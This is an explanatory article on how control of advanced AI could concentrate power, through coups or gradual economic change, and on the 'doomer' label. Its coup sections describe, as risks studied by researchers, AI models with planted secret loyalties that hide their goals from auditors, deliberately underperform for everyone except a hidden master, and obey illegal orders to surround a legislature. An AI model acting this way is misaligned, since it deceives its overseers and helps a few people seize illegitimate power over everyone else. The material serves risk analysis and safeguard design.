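# Concentration of AI power and the charge that warnings about it are doomerism

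## What do concentration of AI power and doomerism mean?

Concentration of AI power means that a few people, companies or governments control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and can use it with little check from others. Some researchers, officials and company leaders count it among the gravest dangers of AI, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner tells it to. *Doomer* is a usually disparaging word for a person who warns that AI may cause catastrophe, and *doomerism* is that person's outlook. Critics have applied the label to many different warnings about AI, and some add that a few companies gain control because people fear AI.

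The definition of concentration requires both control and the lack of a check on it. A company that builds the best AI in the world but answers to courts, competitors and a legislature has a great deal of power without meeting this definition. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a much stricter standard, under which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a successful coup in a large country would be only a step towards concentration, because no government makes all of those decisions today. No company comes close either, since none earns as much as 1% of world output.

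### Where control can sit

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and control can become concentrated at any point in it. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divide the chain into compute, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A slightly different division works better for questions about power: chips and data centres, models, access to the models, and the decisions people make with the models' help.

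Compute means the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. The firms that lead in compute are often not the ones that lead in models. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) shows where the twenty largest AI firms operate in the supply chain. ASML of the Netherlands, TSMC of Taiwan and SK Hynix of South Korea supply critical parts of the hardware and have not moved into building models. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but sell little compute or cloud capacity, though both were adding capacity through partnerships and investment deals. A few giants, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, operate in most or all of the chain. Countries also differ in which parts of the chain they cover. *The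 geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) maps 1,246 firms in 32 economies and finds that most economies specialise in only a few layers of the chain.

A firm that holds one layer of the AI supply chain can still have leverage over another. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a July 2025 policy brief by Gambacorta and Shreeti, gives the example of Amazon, which invested in Anthropic on the condition that Anthropic use Amazon's cloud. Anthropic could therefore lead in models while depending on Amazon, which also builds models, for computing.

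Access to models is a separate matter. A developer can release a model to everyone, offer it to selected customers or keep it inside the company. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models that they have not released, and expects access to the best models to narrow if they become more dangerous or if competition weakens. Open-weight models are the most accessible, because anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone with enough hardware can run and change the models. Running a million copies would still require data centres, which the developer does not give away with the model.

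Decisions are the hardest layer to observe. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development. AI systems from Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and the two companies' security rules determine what information the other members receive, so Apex's executives don't need a majority to shape the council's decisions. Conversely, a head of state who owns no chips and employs no AI researchers may still command a military's AI systems.

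All this limits what we can conclude from market share. In the figures Gambacorta and Shreeti used, mostly from 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips. That is strong evidence of concentration in chips, but much weaker evidence about who will be able to use AI to overrule everyone else.

### Three warnings that people run together

One warning, about loss of control, is that AI systems come to pursue something nobody wanted and people cannot stop them. The technical problem behind it is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Another warning, about misuse, is that people with harmful aims use AI to pursue them, such as a terrorist who gets a model to help design a pathogen. The warning about concentration of power is that a few people gain lasting power over everyone else through AI that obeys them.

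Obedient AI is enough for the last of these. Suppose a president has the army's AI-run drones trained to follow the president's personal orders, even illegal ones. After losing an election, the president orders the drones to surround parliament. They obey, and the president stays in office for life. The drones did what their commander intended, so no AI escaped human control, and better techniques for making AI follow its commander would only have made the plan more reliable. Hadshar lists this kind of command structure among the routes to an AI-enabled coup, which is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters.

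Hadshar also notes that progress against misalignment could remove one restraint on people who want to seize power, since they may hesitate to use AI while they suspect that it could turn on them. But misalignment and AI-enabled seizures of power share some remedies. An audit that looks for hidden goals in a model might catch both a goal that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve the system's official purpose. A secretly loyal system is misaligned from the point of view of the government that bought it, even though it obeys the person who planted the loyalty.

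Writers disagree about how to classify concentration of power among the risks of AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks, which arise as AI spreads through society without anyone intending the result, and classify concentration of power as systemic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats it as deliberate. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, his list of risks includes "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

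Both placements seem right for part of the problem. A coup requires people who plan to seize power, but power could also concentrate in one company without anyone there wanting to rule. This could happen through automated AI research, the use of AI to build better AI, if each improvement sped up the next and widened the company's lead.

Concentration can also be an existential risk. That term covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, although many people take it to mean only extinction. Grey and Segerie include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in their list of existential outcomes. A dictatorship that fell after thirty years could be an enormous catastrophe, but it would not be existential, because people would get the chance to recover from it.

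The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. A developer that withholds a model capable of helping with bioweapons makes misuse harder but also keeps for itself a capability that no one else has.

### From peak oil to p(doom)

The word *doomer* dates back to at least the late sixteenth century, when the playwright Robert Greene used it. Merriam-Webster quotes him and gives two early senses of the word, a person who pronounces a legal sentence and a person who foretells ruin.

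The modern use of the term "doomer" began on the internet, among people who expected oil production to peak and industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a blogger called Doctor Doom described joining these doomers in "black despair" and later leaving them. The blogger divided them into fatalists, who saw no way out, and "powerdowners", who looked forward to a simpler farming society. Doctor Doom accused the powerdowners of secretly wanting people to believe in collapse so that they would give up and accept a new order led by the powerdowners. The same suspicion, that people who warn of catastrophe want power for themselves, is now prominent in the argument about AI.

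In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The next year Jonathan Franzen's essay in *The New Yorker* arguing that climate catastrophe could not be averted made the word more widely known, and climate scientists began to complain that doomers encouraged inaction. Merriam-Webster now defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done.

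That last element fits the AI debate badly. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can get someone called a doomer: that extinction through AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and that it is inevitable. Few people who worry about AI hold the fatalistic view, according to the site. The people whom critics call AI doomers usually ask for something, such as a law, a treaty or more safety research, which they would have no reason to do if they thought the outcome was settled.

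Some people in AI safety circles call their colleagues doomers without malice, but TechTarget found the word more common as an insult than as a name people choose for themselves. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses doomerism differently, to include the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risks. By his definition, a person can assign a substantial probability to disaster without being a doomer.

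The usual shorthand for such a probability is p(doom). The term appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, apparently coined by a programmer, and became widely known in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01%; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, said 10–20%; Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more than 95%. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, probably because a minority gave very high estimates.

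These numbers are hard to compare, partly because people attach different conditions to them. Someone who sees a 40% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century, and a 25% chance of doom if it does, could give their p(doom) as either 25% or 10% (0.4 × 0.25). The bigger difficulty here is that people define doom differently. Someone who expects a permanent AI-backed dictatorship but not extinction could give a figure near 0% or near 100%, depending on whether they count the dictatorship as doom.

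The best-known warning of 2023 was the Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. It is a single sentence of 22 words, gives no numbers, and compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It reads in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format. People who agreed on little else could sign such a short text, but it did not mention how extinction might happen, what governments should do, or concentration of power.

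The executives' signatures immediately drew suspicion. Some commentators saw them as public relations, while others saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms instead of the public.

### Four groups

Some safety researchers fear power grabs. They take AI's future capabilities very seriously, and many also worry about misalignment. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power, and fewer who did so full time.

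Critics of corporate power start from the influence technology companies have now. They distrust talk of extinction, particularly when it comes from people who fund or run those companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of this kind, made that objection to the 2023 statement.

A third camp, advocates of open AI, wants developers to publish models that anyone can run and change. Its members, including LeCun, say that fear of AI concentrates power because frightened governments will write rules that only the largest companies can meet.

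Other people think both dangers are overstated. Some doubt that AI will become powerful enough to cause either, or expect competition and existing institutions to keep power spread out. This group also includes effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress and, according to TechTarget, care little about short-term or long-term risks.

The critics of corporate power and the advocates of open AI both warn that a few companies may control AI, and both attack doomerism. Safety researchers whom they may well call doomers give the same warning, so the dispute does not divide neatly into people who fear concentration and people who mock doomers. People who fear concentration could also disagree about policy. Some could support pacing, the September 2026 proposal that frontier developers slow the rate at which they improve capabilities, as a way to restrain whichever company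 is ahead. Others could oppose it as a pact among the companies that already lead.

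## How could control of advanced AI let a few people seize power?

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs help from many people. Soldiers have to occupy government buildings, officials have to carry out the new ruler's orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this work, so a small group, or even one person, could seize a state without winning many people over. It argues that this could happen in an established democracy as well as in a dictatorship.

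### Why coups have needed people

In a military coup, officers abruptly take control of key institutions and announce that the old government is gone. An executive coup is slower. A head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, until none are left. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

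A military coup can succeed with few soldiers. About 150 overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and support the coup.

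The same dynamic protects mature democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too, so probably nobody would follow a general who announced a coup. People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how it ruled.

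If machines obeyed a single person, that person would not need the army's loyalty before a coup or the public's cooperation after it, because AI could replace strikers and disobedient officials. Eventually, it could also replace the person's allies.

But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, points out that while AI makes a state more capable, it also makes the state's leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaces a million soldiers with one company's robots has far fewer people to persuade, but the company's executives have much more leverage than any soldier had.

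### How many workers could one company run?

Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They assume it beats top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They then estimate how much labour a single AI project could command by 2030.

The research group Epoch AI projected that by 2030 the largest AI company would have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If the company gets 40% of that in practice, its chips would together perform 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, calculations per second.

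Next they divide by the computing power of a human brain. Published estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so the company could run from 1 million to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times the 1,800 hours of an average American worker.

| Calculations per second in a human brain | Copies one company could run | Equivalent in human workers |
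|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

Davidson and colleagues favour the top of the range or higher. They think recent AI progress suggests that the lower estimates of the brain's computation are closer to the truth, and they expect AI systems doing AI research to quickly find more ways to reduce the computation needed. The estimate of a workforce of 1 to 10 billion copies holds only if the brain needs no more than about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

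About 20 million people (counted as full-time workers) do research and development worldwide. Fifty billion workers would be 2,500 times as many, while 5 million would be a quarter as many. Five million would still be extraordinary for one company, but they would not overwhelm the rest of the world's researchers by numbers alone.

The estimate also assumes that AI does as much useful work per calculation as a brain, which nobody can yet check for the kind of AI in question. And it assumes that the company uses all its computing power to run copies, leaving none for training new models or serving ordinary customers. The company could instead run fewer, faster copies. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do 30 eight-hour days of thinking every day, but the company could run only a tenth as many copies with the same computing power.

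Physical work needs robots as well as chips. The authors cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour each to run, a cost that could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. They acknowledge that robots would have to improve a great deal to match people at every task.

### Whose orders would the AI follow?

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors that would make a huge AI workforce a danger to democracy: AI openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Such a workforce isn't a danger if it refuses illegal orders and many people can use it.

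Military AI that is openly loyal to a leader might look ordinary. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and existing military AI follows instructions while its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A president could insist that robot soldiers work the same way. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders, which could make a coup possible even if no one was planning one when the military bought them.

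Companies could make a similar mistake. Suppose an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management decides these would harm productivity. Planting a secret loyalty in the next model might be legal, in which case the AI would do it if an executive asked.

A secret loyalty is harder to create than an open one because it has to survive testing. The model would also have to pursue the interests of whoever secretly controls it flexibly, in situations that person hadn't foreseen, which takes more than a backdoor that makes it misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. According to a 2025 assessment, putting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be hard because the work would require many technical staff. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could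 have AI do the work instead. The loyal models could then build loyal successors, which could design systems for the army. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that when researchers built models with secret loyalties to test auditors, detection remained low overall.

Exclusive access means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. This could happen if rising costs leave fewer frontier developers, or if a government merges them into a single national project. It could also happen inside a company. Today many employees have access to the best internal models, often with few safety restrictions, because they need them for their research. Once AI does the research, executives could take that access away without slowing it. They could also hide how capable their models have become.

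Each risk factor makes the others worse. AI systems that do research and are openly loyal to a leader can plant secret loyalties in new models without a human witness. A leader with exclusive access to a brilliant AI political adviser can ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. A secretly loyal model can do poor work for everyone except its master, which gives the master exclusive access to its real abilities.

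Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He later fears the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the military's robots to surround the White House. He did not set out to become a dictator, and Davidson and colleagues consider gradual stories of this kind the most plausible.

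### How a short lead could become a large one

Even if rivals could catch up in a few months, automated AI research could make exclusive access during those months much more valuable.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and automated research then makes both progress ten times as fast. The rival still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. But the leader now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in 30, so the rival is 30 months behind at the old pace. If the leader automates first, it also progresses quickly while the rival is still slow, and the gap grows further.

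MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same point about economies with a toy model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that is a fixed time ahead of another stays larger by the same ratio. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, that ratio grows. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times the size of the other, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2, even though both follow the same path.

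Davidson estimated that if AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. That would be nine times the old pace, close to the tenfold example. This is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how close AI is to automating AI research. It reports that the company has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

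In November OpenAI reported how often its agents finish research tasks from staff without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may come from staff choosing more suitable tasks, because the mix of tasks changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

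These agents are already valuable enough to change the makeup of a research team. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But researchers also complained about the agents' judgement, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported an earlier finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one human intervention. A chief executive who dismissed the human researchers today would lose the people who choose the ideas and correct the mistakes, and would probably fall behind.

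The Rundown AI reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth a little under six months of progress at the old pace. Automated research may therefore already be widening leads, but by much less than in the tenfold example, and METR's result may not apply to research with vaguer goals.

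A group with a lead in AI software would also have to turn it into a lead in military power to take a capital city. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. If a company has only three months before its rival catches up, the time it takes to build factories and test weapons could matter more than how clever its AI is.

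### From loyal AI to a coup

A flawed command structure is the most direct path to a coup. In Hadshar's example, a president loses an election, and drones under the president's command surround parliament.

If military AI has secret loyalties, someone outside the chain of command can give it orders, so an army with a sound command structure could still lose control of its weapons. The loyalty might start years before the army buys the AI, when a developer makes its internal research models loyal, so checks at purchase could come too late.

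An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could seize power without relying on loyalty, by disabling some of the army's machines and taking over the rest. This seems implausible while militaries use many unrelated systems. It would become easier if one company's AI designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software, because a few flaws could then expose a large part of the arsenal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such a cyberattack would also appeal to foreign enemies, since it would give them control of a country's forces instead of just destroying them.

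Finally, someone could build a new force in secret. Private armies have always been slow to build and hard to hide because they need so many people. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a company replaces its entire staff with AI, develops years' worth of technology in months and builds a vast base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a company at the technological frontier could build an army from scratch very quickly if AI set off explosive industrial growth.

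AI could also help with old-fashioned coups. If most officers relied on the same AI system for strategic advice, plotters could hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. The system would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer would get the message privately from a system they trust. In an executive coup, a president could use AI to enforce laws selectively against opponents or replace the staff of an electoral commission. Governments already have many powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers more often.

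### Would it work?

The argument depends on AI that nobody had in April 2025, and OpenAI's figures measure progress in only one of the relevant abilities. Davidson told AXRP that he had been surprised by how persuasive AI already was in some experiments. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works but not whether a political plan does. However, he thinks a president with obedient robot soldiers wouldn't need a genius adviser, since the strategy would be obvious. That version of the coup depends much more on progress in robotics and an army's willingness to buy the robots than on superhuman intelligence.

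History also counts against the argument that AI could enable a coup in a mature democracy. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had even an attempt. The paper's reply is that this record comes from armies made of people. If democracies are safe because soldiers refuse to join coups, we can learn little from the record about an army of robots. That is right, but soldiers are only one of the protections. Courts, local governments and a free press would still exist when the robots arrived, and people could object before the army bought them.

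The whole army would not have to be automated either. Davidson thinks 10% of the military's AI being loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This resembles the coups in Gabon and Ghana, where most of the army stood aside. But those soldiers stood aside because they were afraid or confused. An army could decide in advance how its AI should respond to a coup, and designing it to do nothing would be a bad choice.

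Close rivals would help prevent some plots more than others. If two companies have similar AI, each can examine the other's models for secret loyalties, and Davidson believes that a second company already provides much of the benefit. The report suggests the field might stay crowded, because more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020 and newcomers can often match an older model cheaply, but it still expects fewer leading projects in future. Rivals do little to stop a president whose robots are openly loyal, because other companies can't install their AI on the government's drones, even though it may be equally good.

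Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different doubt by asking why a plotter would trust the AI. A company that has made a model secretly loyal has shown that a model can hide its goals from testers, so it should worry that the model is hiding other goals from the company. Filan suggested that the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life, might not accept even a 5% chance that the coup would end with the AI in charge.

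Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had taught its model to pass outsiders' tests could still keep better tests of its own that the model had never practised on. He also expects companies to be able to plant loyalties before models can scheme on their own. He conceded that a plotter would need to push the AI into the military quickly, before competitors got there, and that anyone worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. But a president who wrongly believed the AI was loyal could still overthrow the government, and then lose power to the AI.

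The most serious obstacle for a company seems to be practical. A real military would use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and a general-purpose model would have to ensure that its master could control enough of them. Armies already look for foreign spies and sabotage, and their contractors would review the designs. Someone might also test an old copy of the model years later and discover its secret loyalty. A president faces fewer of these problems because the AI's loyalty would not have to be secret.

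When Filan asked for a probability, Davidson gave about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and called the number "very made up". He reached it by supposing that two of the necessary steps each had about a 40% chance, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether it should be higher because either a company or a president could try. The number is mainly a sign of how seriously he takes the risk. He gives about the same probability to a takeover by AI itself.

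A successful coup might also fail to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a sceptical review of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes stop working when AI does the work, and that AI can go on serving the same goals indefinitely. This doesn't fully explain why a coup in a single country would last, because other states could still intervene. Davidson and colleagues therefore add that the country with the best AI might come to dominate the rest, which is a much larger claim than that a coup could succeed.

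### Rules, audits and rival suppliers

The report's safeguards begin with written rules for AI. Developers should train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. Governments should ensure that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that AI used by government does not serve a party's interests.

Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Much like Davidson and colleagues, the company reasons that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation, and that Claude should refuse to help as a soldier or an official might. But the constitution is for Anthropic's general-access models. The company acknowledges that some of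 its specialised models do not fully fit it, and an AI that controls a drone would probably be specialised.

Such rules are hard to write well. In a constitutional crisis, courts, presidents and legislatures disagree about what the law is. A model that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Filan worried about the opposite error, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain that an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might have prevented. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could lock in too much. He suggested that AI could perhaps predict how Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith.

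Developers also have to make sure that models follow the rules. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and the code behind it. They would split development among separate teams, so that different people write the rules and train the model, and have several people review all the code. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check later that nobody has altered it. These measures have to work against the chief executive, who has the most power in the company to switch them off.

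The remaining safeguards divide control. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers, and Davidson suggests that one company's system could steer a robot while another's had the power to shut it down. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Using three contractors would not meet this condition if they all built on the same underlying model.

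However, Davidson and colleagues don't want developers to publish everything. They propose sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research.

The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but they argue that a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies without the companies' agreement, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect that many would-be rulers would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. That is plausible for an executive who gains exclusive access to advanced AI by chance, but less so for a president who has already begun to remove the checks on the office.

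## How could power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

Even if nobody plots a coup, a few people could come to run a country while its constitution stays in force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

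Hadshar's profile describes two forces that could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. Economic change could make some people so wealthy that they can sway governments or ignore them. Epistemic interference, as Hadshar calls it, could leave most people unable to see this happening or organise against it. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about whether either force matters more than outright power grabs. The forces could also strengthen each other, since money buys influence over what people hear, and people who can't tell what is happening are unlikely to vote against it.

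### From wages to capital

Machines have taken over human work for centuries, yet the share of American GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a hundred years. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this stability. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder ones to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, that person has no task left to move on to.

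*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), describes how this could happen inside a large company. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work better than the analyst, for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. The company probably wouldn't fire anyone at first, but it would hire fewer graduates, and then none. Better systems would later take over more senior work, a recession would give the company a reason for layoffs, and eventually only the top executives would remain. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and the value of soft skills to slow this in some industries, and manual jobs to last longer because robots lag behind. But a company that kept its analysts out of kindness would have higher costs than its competitors.

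Workers replaced by AI would lose influence as well as pay. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar points out that anyone who needs that many workers has to convince them the project is at least acceptable. Drago and Laine add that talent is hard to buy, because the best people are hard to identify and often care more about their work than their pay. If an AI system were a brilliant researcher, an investor could make as many copies as the budget allowed. If this became possible in every field, people who started with nothing could no longer rise by being unusually good at something. Whoever owned capital at the time would keep the advantage, and a family's standing might depend on whether a relative had once worked at OpenAI.

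Nobody knows whether AI will replace labour this thoroughly. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers, taken together, gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Their date for automating every occupation was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either date. Wages could even rise for a while if the tasks only people can do became the bottleneck for everything else.

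### When labour's share falls from 60% to 20%

Simple arithmetic helps separate the economic problem from the political one. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year. Workers receive 60% of it, and the owners of capital, such as shares, land and data centres, receive 40%. The government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 15%, rates invented to keep the sums easy. Taxes on wages then provide $180 billion of the government's $240 billion in revenue.

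Now suppose AI takes over so much work that labour's share falls to 20%, while the economy stays the same size. Revenue falls by a quarter, to $180 billion, and workers' take-home pay falls from $420 billion to $140 billion. To replace the lost $280 billion and keep spending $240 billion on public services, the government needs $520 billion. Wage taxes bring in only $60 billion of that. The remaining $460 billion has to come from the owners, so the tax rate on their income has to rise from 15% to 57.5%.

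The owners would be no poorer than at the start, since they would still keep $340 billion after tax. But they would have to give up everything they had gained from automation, and they would have much more money than anyone else to fight the tax with.

AI that could replace this much labour would probably also make the economy grow, which changes the result a great deal:

| $ billion a year | Before | Labour's share falls, economy stays the same size | Labour's share falls, economy doubles |
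|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Tax on owners' income at 15% | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 180 | 360 |
| Wages' part of revenue | 75% | 33% | 33% |
| Tax rate on owners that would keep services and workers' incomes at their old level | 15% | 57.5% | 16.25% |

If the economy doubles, the government can protect everyone's old standard of living by raising the owners' tax rate little more than one percentage point. If it triples, as America's does by 2035 in Hadshar's fictional scenario, total wages return to $600 billion without any redistribution. But millions of people could still be out of work, because those wages might go to the few whose skills remained scarce.

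Growth does not improve workers' relative position. Wages provide a third of revenue however large the economy becomes, and restoring workers' old share would still take a tax of 57.5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People live well, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP today, so most businesses have to care what ordinary people want. They would have less reason to if a few owners and the companies they controlled had most of the buying power.

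The example ignores the shares that many workers own through their pensions and the taxes that governments collect on consumption and property. It also assumes that owners can't move their income abroad. Drago and Laine think that competition between countries would discourage the necessary taxes, because a government that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, which argues that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy. That history gives much more reason to doubt that governments would adopt a tax of 57.5% than one of 16.25%.

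### Governments that live on AI companies

Governments have reasons besides elections to look after their citizens. Schools and courts make people more productive, and productive people pay more tax. Charles Tilly argued that states developed more responsive institutions because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on his work, call this pressure implicit, unlike explicit controls such as voting, and warn that its importance is easy to miss because no one has ever seen a state without it.

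Drago and Laine compare AI's possible effect on governments to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate anyone beyond the people who get the oil to port. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have even less reason, because AI could also do the work of its officials and soldiers. It would also have less reason to develop other industries, because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out.

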